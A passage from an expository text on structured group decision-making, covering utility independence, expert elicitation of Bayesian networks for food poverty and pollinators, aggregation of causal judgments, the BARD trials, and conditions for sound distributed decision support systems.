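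The ranking part needs a utility function, and in an emergency there would be no time to negotiate one. Leonelli and Smith explain that potential users usually agree on it beforehand in workshops, where they work out their preferences using simple hypothetical accidents. The attributes were usually health, public acceptability and cost. RODOS also shows how each option does on each factor, because researchers had found that decision-makers reject even accurate recommendations if they come without reasons.

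These changes didn't guarantee that every relevant factor appeared. The RODOS output for 706,000 people, quoted earlier, gives figures for cancers and cost. The full version adds hereditary effects but has no column for stress or public acceptability, so a committee using it would have to remember to consider those factors.

Argyris and French also worry that analysts have since become too attached to what they learned at Chernobyl. Later studies of nuclear accidents have repeatedly used broadly the same criteria, and some may have neglected the environment. An accident elsewhere could raise different concerns. If so, Chernobyl may have affected the analysts much as the four sample objectives affected the MBA students.

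### How the attributes combine

A group that has agreed on its attributes can still disagree about whether the value of a gain on one attribute depends on the levels of the others. Decision theorists distinguish three conditions. In the table, each condition concerns how preferences about exam results relate to health, where h is a level of health and e is a level of exam results.

| Condition | What the group has to accept | In symbols |
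|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | It ranks certain exam results in the same order whatever the state of health | If (h, e) is at least as good as (h, e′) for one h, the same holds for every h |
| Utility independence | It also makes the same choices between gambles on exam results whatever the state of health | u(h, e) = f(h) + g(h) × u₂(e), where g(h) is positive |
| Additive independence | Only the chances for each attribute separately matter, and not which results occur together | u(h, e) = f₁(h) + f₂(e) |

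The conditions get stricter from top to bottom. The council would break the first condition if it treated spare school meals as an attribute, because having more of them is good when many children are hungry and wasteful when few are. Here, the failure suggests that spare meals are a means to an end, and the council can replace them with health and cost.

Exam results probably meet the first condition, since higher pass rates are better whether pupils are healthy or ill. They may not meet the second. The council might prefer an even chance of a 40 or 80 per cent pass rate to a certain 60 per cent when children are healthy, but choose the certain 60 per cent when their health is bad.

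If each attribute is utility independent of the other, only one family of utility functions is possible. To see why, let u₁ and u₂ be the scores for health and exam results, each running from 0 at worst to 1 at best. Let overall utility be 0 when both are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. Let k₁ be the utility of the best health with the worst exam results, and k₂ the utility of the worst health with the best exam results.

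1. With the worst exam results, overall utility is k₁u₁, because it rises from 0 to k₁ as health improves.
2. With the best exam results, it rises from k₂ to 1. Utility independence requires gambles on health to look the same as before, so the rise must again be proportional to u₁, which gives k₂ + (1 − k₂)u₁.
3. At any fixed level of health, overall utility must move in proportion to u₂ from the first value to the second.

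Putting these together gives

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

The last term is the *interaction*. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, it disappears and leaves the weighted sum u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂. If they add up to less than 1, good health and good exam results together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. If they add up to more than 1, each partly makes up for the lack of the other.

The interaction can change a decision even when the two attributes count equally. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 on health and 0.2 on exam results, and another scores 0.54 on both. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.5, there is no interaction and the first policy has the higher utility, 0.55 to 0.54. If both are 0.35, the interaction has a coefficient of 0.3 and the second policy has the higher utility, 0.47 to 0.44.

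Leonelli and Smith give the general version for any number of attributes, with a coefficient for each attribute and each combination of attributes. The council's four attributes would need 15 coefficients (4 for single attributes, 6 for pairs, 4 for triples and 1 for all four together), compared with 4 for the weighted sum.

Additive independence is the most common assumption in practice because a sum is simple to explain and reduces what experts have to supply later. Smith and colleagues assumed it for both RODOS and the food poverty system, though their methods don't require it.

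### Testing the weighted sum without weights

A group can check whether a weighted sum suits it before anyone proposes a weight. The facilitator asks members to compare two gambles:

- an even chance that health and exam results are both at their best or both at their worst
- an even chance of the best health with the worst exam results, or the worst health with the best exam results

In each gamble, health and exam results each have an even chance of being at their best. Someone with additive preferences cares only about those separate chances, so they must be indifferent between the gambles. In the two-attribute form, the first gamble has an expected utility of 1/2 and the second has (k₁ + k₂)/2. The first minus the second is (1 − k₁ − k₂)/2, which is half the interaction coefficient. Indifference therefore means there is no interaction, whatever the individual values of k₁ and k₂. Preferring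 the first gamble means the interaction is positive, and preferring the second means it is negative.

One such question is enough if the members have already accepted that health and exam results are each utility independent of the other. Otherwise they could be indifferent at the extremes but not in between, so the facilitator has to repeat the question with other levels of both.

Argyris and French compare two strategies to criticise standard practice in planning for nuclear accidents. One has an even chance of restoring both the towns and the countryside, and otherwise restores neither. The other restores exactly one, with an even chance of each. Argyris and French expect people dealing with a disaster to prefer the second because it guarantees that something will recover, an attitude known as *correlation aversion*. But a weighted sum gives both strategies the same expected score, whatever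 the weights. They argue that analysts shouldn't rule out such a preference before asking about it.

They add that a multiplicative utility function would always rank the first strategy higher. That is true if the function simply multiplies the two scores together. But the two-attribute form above ranks the second strategy higher whenever k₁ + k₂ > 1, so a group can keep utility independence and still hedge.

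The answers should be interpreted with caution, because many people find gambles hard to think about. Argyris and French cite a nuclear planning exercise in which eliciting utility functions went so badly that the researchers questioned whether the results represented the participants' attitudes to risk. Choosing between two gambles is easier than supplying a whole function, but it still helps if the facilitator asks again in different words and has people explain their choices.

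The test would have been useful in Warwickshire, where participants thought the value of attainment sometimes depended on health. A councillor who thinks good exam results do little for a child too ill to use them will prefer the first gamble, while one who dreads a year in which everything goes wrong will prefer the second.

Those two councillors can't both accept a weighted sum, but they can both accept the two-attribute form, since it covers either view. They would then have utility consensus and disagree only about whether k₁ and k₂ add up to more or less than 1. Using the same kind of form for all four attributes could leave up to 15 coefficients to settle later. The council might reasonably test each pair first and keep only the interactions that someone cares about.

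## How does a group agree on what depends on what?

Once the council has chosen its attributes, it knows what to forecast, but not which facts the forecasts should take into account. Malnutrition admissions might depend on food prices, wages, benefits, the weather and much else, and an economist and a nutritionist may pick different ones. Before they can forecast together, they have to reach structural consensus, which means agreeing on what depends on what.

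### Asking about the missing arrows

Experts describing a system usually say what affects what, and a facilitator can draw an arrow for each claim. But people looking at the diagram easily overlook the missing arrows, which represent the independence claims. In *Customised Structural Elicitation*, Wilkerson and Smith (2018) therefore turn each missing arrow into a question.

One of their examples is a simplified version of meetings with experts on hunger in the United States. The experts describe a neighbourhood by four quantities: income available for food, use of government benefits, food insecurity (how many households lack reliable access to enough food) and long-term health. They agree that income and benefits both affect food insecurity, and that food insecurity affects health. That gives three arrows and leaves three pairs unconnected, so the facilitator asks three questions:

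- If we know how much food insecurity there is, does income tell us anything more about long-term health?
- If we know how much food insecurity there is, do benefits tell us anything more about long-term health?
- Does income tell us anything about the use of benefits?

If the question about income and benefits reminds the experts that income determines who is eligible, they add an arrow between the two. They had left it out only because they hadn't thought of the connection while thinking about hunger.

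The facilitator should ask whether knowing one thing would help the group predict another, rather than whether one affects the other. For example, seeing a wet lawn helps you work out whether it has rained, even though the lawn doesn't make it rain. If asked "Does the lawn affect the rain?", people will say no, and the group may wrongly record that the lawn is irrelevant to the rain.

The answers also depend on which cases the group has in mind. Wilkerson and Smith describe a model of American schools that could offer free breakfast to every pupil, an option open only to schools where at least 80 per cent of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price meals. Among these schools, the experts thought the offer affected test results only through the number of pupils who ate breakfast. If the model had included richer schools, the offer would also have been a sign of poverty, and the experts would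 have needed an arrow from it directly to test results.

### Two rules for the answers

Barons and colleagues ask everyone in the group to accept two rules about such answers. The notation X ⊥ Y | Z means that once we know Z, learning X wouldn't help us predict Y.

- *Symmetry*: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z.
- *Perfect composition*: X ⊥ (Y, Z) | W holds exactly when X ⊥ Z | W and X ⊥ Y | (W, Z) both hold.

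Perfect composition means that if knowing Y and Z together doesn't help you predict X, then knowing Z alone doesn't help, and neither does knowing Y once you know Z. The reverse is also true. Probabilities obey both rules, so a group that follows them can add numbers later without contradicting itself.

A group can use these rules to derive new statements from those its experts have made. Suppose the council's experts make two judgements about school meals. The first is that once they know the health figures, exam results wouldn't help them predict cost. The second is that once they know the health figures and the exam results, figures on social cohesion wouldn't help either.

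1. The two judgements are cost ⊥ exams | health and cost ⊥ cohesion | (health, exams).
2. Perfect composition joins them into cost ⊥ (exams, cohesion) | health.
3. The group can split the pair in the other order, which gives cost ⊥ cohesion | health.
4. By symmetry, cohesion ⊥ cost | health.

So once the experts know the health figures, cost shouldn't help them predict social cohesion. None of them said this, and somebody might disagree. A councillor could argue that an expensive scheme would force the council to close youth clubs, which would harm social cohesion. If she is right, at least one of the original judgements is wrong, and the group has found the mistake before anyone has estimated a probability.

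The facilitator can also use symmetry to ask each question in a second way. In the breakfast example, the experts could consider a school where they already knew how many pupils ate breakfast, and ask either whether test results would help them predict absence or whether absence would help them predict test results. The questions are logically equivalent, but Wilkerson and Smith suggest that the second may remind people that pupils who miss lessons do worse in exams.

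But a group can't just add up separate answers. If you toss two coins and want to know whether they match, seeing only one doesn't help, because you need to see both. To use perfect composition, the experts have to judge one coin as if they had already seen the other.

### From health back to the weather

Barons and colleagues build a network backwards from the attributes, which they call level 1. They ask the people who would forecast each attribute what they would need to know first. Those inputs become level 2. Once each input is defined precisely enough to pass the clarity test, the facilitator asks what people would need to know to forecast it. The group repeats this until the remaining inputs are either already known or too remote to make much difference.

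For UK food poverty, one line of questions led from health to bees:

| Level | Quantity | One thing its forecasters need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health, as affected by malnutrition | What it costs to feed a household |
| 2 | Cost of a standard basket of food | How plentiful certain fruits are |
| 3 | Abundance of those fruits | How many pollinators there are |
| 4 | Abundance of bees and other pollinators | Weather and the state of the environment |
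| 5 | Weather and environment | Longer-term changes in climate |

The group then lists the quantities in *causal order*, with each input before the quantities it helps to predict: weather, pollinators, fruit, food cost, health. Finally, it draws an arrow to each quantity from each of its inputs.

With the five quantities in this order, the group needs only four statements instead of a question about each of the ten pairs. Each quantity after the first gets one statement, which names the earlier quantities that matter to it and treats the rest as irrelevant. The statement for health is that once we know the cost of food, also knowing the weather, pollinators and fruit harvest doesn't help us predict health. Someone might object that in a cold winter families spend more on heating and less on food, even if food prices stay the same. If so, the model needs an arrow directly from weather to health.

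Barons and colleagues say that the most remote quantities tend to have the least effect on how the options compare. For example, if a change at each level produces a change half as large at the next, a change in the weather is only one-sixteenth of its original size by the time it reaches health. The group can often use a simple estimate for a remote quantity and ignore its uncertainty. Barons and colleagues still suggest going one level deeper than seems necessary, in case this reveals a connection between quantities at the level above.

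A group needs to take more care with a remote quantity if it affects the attributes by several routes, as the weather does if it changes both harvests and heating bills, or if an option would change it directly. Wilkerson and Smith say a group can treat benefits as one quantity if it wants to compare raising all of them with leaving them alone. If an option would change only school meals, school meals need their own place in the network. A group therefore has to check its network whenever it adds an option.

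When different panels look after different quantities, an arrow between two panels' quantities also means that one panel must supply figures to the other. In Smith, Barons and Leonelli's *Structuring Probabilistic Judgments for Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015), panels planning for nuclear accidents first agree on what might influence what, then supply predictions about the power station, the spread of radiation and its effects on health. Barons and colleagues add that the panel receiving a forecast should decide what the forecast covers. For example, meteorologists might usually forecast average temperatures, but bee experts need to know how many days will be warm enough for bees to fly.

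### When the arrows form a loop

Some real systems contain feedback, but a Bayesian network can't contain a loop. One of the American experts pointed out that chronic illness and medical bills leave families with less money for food. Since income affects food insecurity, and food insecurity affects health, an arrow from health back to income would complete a loop.

The usual solution is to add dates to the variables. This year's health can affect next year's income without affecting this year's income. Barons and colleagues did the same with pollinators, because the number of bees that enter the winter affects how many there are the following season.

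The group then has to choose a time step. Crops follow a yearly cycle, pollinators live for weeks, and an annual survey counts honey bees. The pollinator team chose a year. Barons and colleagues advise putting the decision-makers' timescale first, even if some experts would prefer a finer one. If no time step removes the loop, the group can drop a weak or disputed arrow, or use a more general graph that allows loops but is harder to understand and calculate with.

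A tree of events sometimes suits a problem better than a network. Wilkerson and Smith tried to draw a network for food benefit applications, with variables for whether people apply, what the decision is and whether their payment card works. To complete it, experts would have had to estimate the probability that someone who never applied was accepted. A tree worked better because it left out such impossible combinations. It was also closer to how people described the process, as a story told in order.

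### How the pollinator network grew

The pollinator network went through several drafts. A small team of academics with expertise in Bayesian networks, bee diseases and species distribution drew the first in 2014. In that draft, pollinator numbers depended on food, nesting sites and disease, which in turn depended on weather, pesticides, competition and land use.

The team searched the scientific literature and found that weather mattered in more ways than they had thought. For instance, it affects honey bee parasites, as well as the weeds and crop pests that influence farmers' choice of pesticide. The team then interviewed beekeepers, queen breeders, honey producers, government specialists and researchers, some of whom marked changes on the diagram themselves. Experts added the beekeeper's competence and the direct effects of weather, since a long winter can kill a colony. Another expert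 suggested showing treatments alongside the diseases they treat, so that users could compare specific interventions.

Barons and colleagues report that none of the experts' opinions were mutually exclusive, so they call the result a consensus. But most of the experts were correcting a diagram that someone else had drawn. People who comment on a draft may accept its shape and only suggest additions, so the team can't tell whether the experts would have drawn something similar themselves. The team built the wider food network in much the same way, by reviewing the literature and then showing the result to experts.

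The team could also check each draft for claims that nobody had made deliberately. To find out whether two quantities are relevant to each other in a network, given what we already know, there is a mechanical test:

1. Keep those quantities, whatever we already know, and everything upstream of any of them.
2. Draw a line between any two quantities with arrows into the same third one.
3. Ignore the direction of the arrows, and delete whatever we already know.
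4. If no path still connects the two quantities, they are irrelevant to each other.

In the American neighbourhood, before the experts connect income and benefits, nothing is upstream of either, so no path joins them and they are irrelevant to each other. But if we already know how much food insecurity there is, we draw a line between them in step 2, because both have arrows into food insecurity. The line remains after we delete food insecurity, so income and benefits may now be relevant to each other. For example, if a neighbourhood has low incomes but little food insecurity, its residents are probably receiving a lot of benefits. A facilitator can explain such implications to the experts in plain language and ask whether they agree.

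### What to do with a disputed arrow

The pollinator experts didn't seriously disagree, but other groups will. Barons and colleagues suggest a rule for disputes about whether one thing depends on another. If members strongly disagree, the group assumes for now that the dependence exists and examines the evidence later. If they broadly agree that any dependence would be weak, the group leaves it out and reconsiders when members understand the system better.

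The rule reflects the different consequences of the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary arrow means extra work. In the earlier school meals network, adding an arrow between exam results and cost would raise the number of probabilities from 44 to 124. But if exam results turn out not to affect cost, experts can give cost the same probabilities whatever the exam results are, and the forecasts will be the same as without the arrow.

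That work can take a long time. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), experts needed about two months, with a two-hour interview every two weeks, to supply the probabilities for part of an influence diagram about the oesophagus. They said the method was much easier than any they had used before.

Leaving out an arrow that should be there can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose pollinators have a 20 per cent chance of failing next year, imported fruit has a 20 per cent chance of running short, and prices soar only if both happen. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if bad weather tends to cause both, imports might run short in 60 per cent of the years when pollinators fail, which makes the chance 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A food reserve that costs £1 million and would save £12.5 million if prices soared has an expected saving of £0.5 million if the chance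 is 0.04 and £1.5 million if it is 0.12. A government that left out the connection would reject a reserve worth buying, even if both its 20 per cent estimates were correct.

The advice to leave out weak dependences is more questionable, because many weak ones can add up. Suppose each of ten crops has a 15 per cent chance of failing in a bad summer and a 5 per cent chance in a good one, and the two kinds of summer are equally likely. Each crop then has a 10 per cent chance of failing overall. Learning that one crop has failed raises the chance that another has failed only to 12.5 per cent, so experts could reasonably call the connection weak. Yet the chance that at least half the crops fail is about 0.50 per cent, three times the 0.16 per cent the group would calculate if it treated the crops as independent. A group concerned about rare disasters should therefore judge weak dependences together.

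Modellers also differ in how they treat disputed links. In the school breakfast model, Wilkerson and Smith left out a link between absence and disciplinary problems, "at least in this first instance", because researchers disagreed about it. Under Barons and colleagues' rule, they should have kept the link unless the experts agreed that it was weak.

Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2021), in *A decision support system for addressing food security in the United Kingdom*, add that if a dispute continues, a sensitivity analysis can usually show whether the dependence is worth including. The group can model the strongest dependence that any member believes in and see whether the ranking of options changes. If it doesn't, members can drop the arrow from the model without agreeing on who was right.

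The rule doesn't settle disputes about direction. If one expert thinks conflict causes hunger and another thinks hunger causes conflict, keeping both arrows creates a loop. Barons and colleagues' advice for loops then conflicts with their advice for disputes, because it lets the group drop a disputed arrow that it would otherwise keep.

### Why the group can't just vote

Each member could instead draw a network, and the group could keep the arrows that most members include. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) shows that these arrows can form a cycle. In its example, an aid agency consults three experts about crop yields (A), famine (B) and political conflict (C). Expert 1 draws A → B → C, expert 2 draws B → C → A, and expert 3 draws C → A → B.

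| | Crop yields → famine | Famine → conflict | Conflict → crop yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Votes in favour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each expert's network is free of loops, but all three arrows win a majority, and together they form a loop. The agency then can't multiply the experts' probabilities as it would in a Bayesian network. If each quantity is either high or low and always matches the one before it in the loop, multiplying the three conditional probabilities gives 1 for "all high" and 1 for "all low". The total is 2, but probabilities must add up to 1.

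Bradley and colleagues prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more variables, no method of combining networks can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for any set of networks without loops.
- It always produces a network without loops.
- It decides on each arrow only from members' views about that arrow, and treats including it and leaving it out alike.
- It doesn't always adopt the same person's network.

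The theorem is related to Arrow's. In both, a group votes separately on logically connected questions, and the answers may be inconsistent.

A group can avoid the loop by agreeing on a time order first. If everyone accepts that only earlier events can affect later ones, every arrow the group chooses will point forwards. The aid agency could distinguish this year's crops from next year's, and put famine and conflict between them. This year's crops could then affect famine, famine could affect conflict, and conflict could affect next year's crops. Barons and colleagues' causal order also prevents loops. It makes their rule for disputes safer too, because the group can keep every disputed arrow that respects the order without creating a loop.

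Even with an agreed order, a majority vote on each arrow can remove a dependence that every expert believes in. Suppose three experts all think that drought leads to famine, one through failed crops, another through dying livestock and the third through disease. Each arrow gets only one vote, so the majority's network has no arrows, and drought appears irrelevant to famine.

Asking about irrelevance shows more precisely where the aid agency's experts disagree. Expert 1 thinks that once we know about famine, crop yields tell us nothing more about conflict. Expert 2 thinks that once we know about conflict, crop yields tell us nothing more about famine. Expert 3 thinks that once we know about crop yields, famine tells us nothing more about conflict. Two of the three experts reject each claim, so a majority vote would connect every pair of quantities. The agency could make coherent forecasts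 from such a network once it had chosen an order for the quantities, but it would need as many probabilities as if the experts had made no claims of irrelevance. It would also have to settle the direction of the arrows before it could judge its options. Experts 1 and 2 would expect food aid to reduce conflict, but expert 3 would not.

Bradley and colleagues nevertheless recommend settling the arrows before combining probabilities, because averaging probabilities first can destroy independences that everyone accepts.

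### Drawing alone, then together

A computer system called BARD deals with disagreement by having people draw their own networks before seeing anyone else's. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues developed it for a US government programme to improve intelligence analysis (*BARD*, 2020). It is based on the *Delphi method*, in which people answer a question separately and anonymously, see one another's answers and then revise their own.

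A group goes through six steps: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, entering probabilities, testing the network on different scenarios and writing a report. At each step, members must share their own attempt before they can see other people's work. They can then discuss that work under pseudonyms, copy parts of it and return to earlier steps. Unlike the experts who corrected the pollinator team's draft, they start without seeing anyone else's diagram.

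In BARD, a facilitator assembles the group's network instead of combining the arrows by vote. The facilitator encourages members to resolve their disagreements and makes the final decision if they can't. The facilitator may also adopt one member's entire network. This avoids loops, but the group may end up with a structure that some members don't accept.

In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the complete system over five weeks. They randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams using BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Everyone received three problems, two of them in two parts, and markers scored the written reports without being told who had used BARD.

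| Problem | Points available | Mean for people working alone | Mean for BARD teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The differences were very large, between 1.4 and 2.2 times the standard deviation of the scores of people working alone. About half the participants in each condition dropped out, but only four of the 25 teams were lost.

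The trial compared teams that had BARD with individuals who didn't, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of working together. Korb and colleagues didn't have the resources to test teams without BARD, though they think such teams would have been very unlikely to do better. Participants had to understand written puzzles that stated the relevant probabilities and had correct answers, whereas the pollinator experts had to decide how a real system works.

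An earlier trial makes the benefit of teamwork harder to judge. Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested a version of BARD for individuals. According to Korb and colleagues, its users scored 48 per cent of the available points, against 32 per cent for a control group. In the later trial, BARD teams scored 41 per cent and people working alone 17 per cent. Korb and colleagues take the wider gap with teams as some evidence that collaboration helped. But the gap was wider because the control group did much worse, and the teams scored lower than the individual BARD users had. The trials differed in their participants, payments and one of their problems, so neither comparison is conclusive.

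Another experiment focused on choosing variables and arrows. People who had used BARD before drew a structure for a new problem, saw other structures that supposedly came from their group, rated them and revised their own. Korb and colleagues report that the revised structures were closer to the correct ones by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. This is the most direct evidence that seeing other people's structures helps people improve their own. But the researchers had collected and selected the other structures beforehand, so participants never had to agree on a structure with anyone.

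## What does an agreed structure guarantee when the numbers arrive?

Once a group has agreed on its options, attributes and network, it can ask its expert panels for numbers. It then needs an *integrating decision support system* to combine the panels' outputs into one expected utility score for each option. Smith and colleagues worked out what the group must have agreed on, and what evidence the panels can use, for those scores to make sense.

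### Three tests for a combined system

Smith and colleagues combine policy, utility and structural consensus into a *common knowledge class*, written (U, D, S). U is the set of utility functions the group allows, D is the set of options, and S is the set of variables and statements about how they depend on one another. In the school meals case, U could contain every weighted sum of the four attribute scores, D contains the three eligibility levels, and S contains the agreed network.

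They then define three properties that a system can have:

- It is *adequate* if the panels' outputs are enough to calculate one expected utility for every option, under every utility function the group allows.
- It is *sound* if it is adequate and a single person who accepted the agreed structure could also adopt every panel's beliefs without contradicting herself.
- It is *distributed* if each panel can work alone and the combined beliefs depend only on the beliefs the panels reach in this way.

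The supraBayesian is an imagined single person who holds the group's beliefs. If panel i delivers the summaries Πᵢ(d) for option d, adequacy means that the expected utility of d is a function of Π₁(d), …, Πₘ(d) for every d in D and every utility function in U. If θᵢ is the set of unknown quantities that panel i covers, soundness means that the supraBayesian can adopt every panel i's beliefs about θᵢ at the same time.

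All three properties concern how the numbers fit together. A system can have all of them and still make bad forecasts.

### When two good estimates aren't enough

Smith and colleagues illustrate adequacy with an example in which food may become contaminated and quality controls may fail to catch it. The public is exposed only if both happen. Suppose a panel on food production puts the chance of contamination at 0.1, and a panel on quality control puts the chance that the controls fail at 0.1. Even if both panels are right, the chance of exposure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

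| How contamination and failure are related | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| The controls never fail when food is contaminated | 0 |
| The two are independent | 0.01 |
| The controls always fail when food is contaminated | 0.1 |

If an extra laboratory check costs £200,000 and would prevent an outbreak costing £10 million, its expected benefit is between nothing and £1 million. The group can't tell whether to buy the check, so the system isn't adequate.

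The group has to ask the second panel how likely the controls are to fail if the food is contaminated, because more precise estimates of the same two numbers wouldn't help. If the answer is 0.3, the chance of exposure is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, the expected benefit is £300,000, and the check is worth buying. Smith and colleagues warn that a group that collects its numbers before settling the structure may have no valid way to combine them.

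### What the utility function requires

How much information the panels must supply also depends on the utility function. Suppose contaminated food costs £1 million in wasted stock, a failure of the controls costs £500,000 in repairs, each has a probability of 0.1, and the group cares only about the total cost. The expected cost is 0.1 × £1 million + 0.1 × £500,000 = £150,000, whether or not the two problems tend to occur together. With an additive utility, each panel needs to report only its mean.

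If the group cares about exposure instead, utility depends on the product of the two events. The means may then not be enough, even if everyone agrees that the events are independent, because the panels may be unsure of the underlying rates. Suppose each panel thinks its own rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, so both report a mean of 0.1. If the two rates are unrelated, the chance of exposure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But a badly run factory might have high rates of both. If the rates always go together, the chance is equally likely to be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 or 0, which averages 0.02.

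In general, for rates θ₁ and θ₂,

expected value of θ₁θ₂ = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + (covariance of θ₁ and θ₂)

The group therefore also has to agree on *panel independence*, meaning that learning one panel's quantities wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about another's. People could easily overlook this because they have already agreed that contamination and failure are independent once the rates are known, but panel independence concerns their uncertainty about the rates themselves.

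Utility functions that curve require variances too. In Warwickshire, Smith and colleagues used the form 1 − exp(−cy) for attributes such as exam results, where y is the result and a larger c means more caution. If y is normally distributed, this ranks options by

mean of y − ½ × c × (variance of y)

Smith, Barons and Leonelli's *Decision Focused Inference on Networked Probabilistic Systems* gives a small example of how such variances build up. A nutrition panel forecasts an index of malnutrition, and an education panel uses it to forecast test scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nutrition panel expects an index of 10, with a variance of 4. The education panel expects a score of 82 minus about 2 points for each point on the index. It gives the 2 a variance of 0.25, and random variation in scores adds a variance of 9.

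The expected score is 82 − 2 × 10 = 62. Its variance is

0.25 × (10² + 4) + 2² × 4 + 9 = 51

If the nutrition panel had passed on only its mean of 10, the education panel would have calculated a variance of 0.25 × 10² + 9 = 34. With c = 0.1, the policy is worth 62 − 2.55 = 59.45 using the full variance, but 60.30 using 34. A safer policy with an expected score of 60 and a variance of 9 is worth 59.55. The safer policy is therefore the better choice, but it would rank second if the nutrition panel left out its uncertainty. Early versions of RODOS passed only averages between their components because fuller calculations were too demanding at the time.

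The panels can avoid this without exchanging their whole models. *Bayesian decision support for complex systems with many distributed experts* (Leonelli and Smith, 2015) develops a method in which panels pass expected utility scores to one another. Here the education panel would work out the expected utility as a formula involving the malnutrition index, and the nutrition panel would fill in the index's mean and variance.

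### Four conditions for working separately

An adequate system can still go wrong when new evidence arrives. Suppose the contamination and failure rates are either both 0 or both 0.2. The production panel then finds a contaminated item, so its rate must be 0.2. Anyone who knew the rates were equal would conclude that the failure rate is also 0.2 and put the chance of exposure at 0.04. But the quality panel, working alone, still reports 0.1, and the system calculates 0.02. The system's score is definite but doesn't follow from what the group knows.

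Smith and colleagues' main theorem gives four conditions that rule this out. Let I₀ be the evidence all the panels share, Iᵢᵢ the evidence panel i uses about its own quantities, I\* the combined Iᵢᵢ of all the panels, and I₊ all the evidence the system admits. Let θ₋ᵢ be the quantities the other panels cover.

| Condition | What the group has to accept | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Delegable | The shared evidence and each panel's evidence on its own field cover everything relevant in the admitted evidence | I₊ ⊥ θ given I₀, I\* |
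| Separately informed | If we knew a panel's quantities, its evidence wouldn't help us estimate anyone else's | Iᵢᵢ ⊥ θ₋ᵢ given I₀, θᵢ |
| Cutting | Once a panel has used its own evidence, the evidence other panels use wouldn't improve its estimates, even if it knew their quantities | I\* ⊥ θᵢ given I₀, Iᵢᵢ, θ₋ᵢ |
| Commonly separated | On the shared evidence alone, the panels' quantities are independent | θ₁, …, θₘ independent given I₀ |

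The system isn't delegable if the quality panel has a report about contamination that it hasn't passed on. It isn't separately informed if the production panel estimates contamination only from food that has reached the shops, because contamination in that food also depends on the controls. It isn't cutting if the quality panel's own records contain information about contamination that the production panel would want. The badly run factory breaks the cutting condition.

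If an adequate system meets all four conditions, it is sound and distributed, and everyone knows that the supraBayesian agrees with each panel about its own field. The proof uses only symmetry and perfect composition, the two rules about relevance that the group accepted when it built its network. With two panels, it runs like this for panel 1:

1. Because the panels are commonly separated, θ₁ ⊥ θ₂ given I₀.
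2. Because they are separately informed, I₁₁ ⊥ θ₂ given I₀ and θ₁. Perfect composition joins this to step 1, so θ₂ ⊥ (θ₁, I₁₁) given I₀.
3. Splitting the pair in the other order gives θ₁ ⊥ θ₂ given I₀ and I₁₁.
4. Because the system is cutting, I\* ⊥ θ₁ given I₀, I₁₁ and θ₂. Together with step 3, this gives θ₁ ⊥ I\* given I₀ and I₁₁.
5. Delegability extends this from I\* to I₊, so θ₁ ⊥ I₊ given I₀ and I₁₁.

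Panel 1 therefore believes the same things about θ₁ as someone who had seen all the admitted evidence would, even though the panel has seen only the shared evidence and its own. The proof doesn't use probabilities, so it also covers other ways of reasoning about uncertainty that satisfy the two rules.

### Which data the panels can use

A second theorem covers what happens as data accumulate. The *likelihood* of some data is how probable they would be for each possible value of the unknown quantities. Data are *panel separable* if their likelihood splits into one factor per panel:

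L(θ₁, θ₂) = L₁(θ₁) × L₂(θ₂)

An adequate system stays sound and distributed if it meets the four conditions at the start, accepts only separable data, and satisfies a technical condition on the starting probabilities. It loses both properties if the data fail to separate over some range of values that the group considers possible.

Data separate if each panel runs its own experiment, but not if inspectors check 100 items and record only that 5 exposed the public, without noting which items were contaminated or which controls failed. In the inspection case, the likelihood is proportional to (θ₁θ₂)⁵ × (1 − θ₁θ₂)⁹⁵, which depends only on the product of the contamination rate and the failure rate. A product of about 0.05 could mean a contamination rate of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, or the reverse. The rates were independent before the inspection, but now anything the group learns about one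 should change its view of the other.

Smith and colleagues say the conditions of the main theorem are "in no sense automatic". They report that missing values almost inevitably stop data from separating, and that unmeasured common causes can do the same. Complete random samples do separate in an ordinary Bayesian network, and so do well-designed randomised experiments if the group accepts that the arrows represent causes and that setting a variable to a level has the same effect as observing it at that level.

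The panels also need a single source for any variable they share, such as the oil prices mentioned earlier or the floods that Barons and colleagues describe, which could disrupt both food production and distribution.

For evidence that can't be divided up, Smith and colleagues recommend an *admissibility protocol*, an agreed set of rules about what evidence the system can take in. They compare it to the standards that Cochrane reviews apply to medical studies. Such a protocol can exclude useful evidence. It would keep the 100 inspections out of the calculation, even though they directly measured exposure, which the group most wants to know about. Smith and colleagues do let groups use some of the excluded evidence to check the results. They also have early results suggesting that approximate methods can keep the panels separate even when the data would not.

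The developers of a food poverty system reported, while they were still building it, that they could plausibly structure most parts so that panels could work separately, and that a few hundred inputs gave decent support. Their own account suggests that groups can meet the conditions, at least approximately, if they choose their panels and data with the conditions in mind.

### A false agreement that no panel can see

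In the earlier example of two panels that studied the same 100 items, the system put the chance of exposure at 0.25, although contamination and failure had occurred together in only 5 items. The full table, of which each panel saw only its own totals, must have looked like this:

| | Controls failed | Controls worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Not contaminated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
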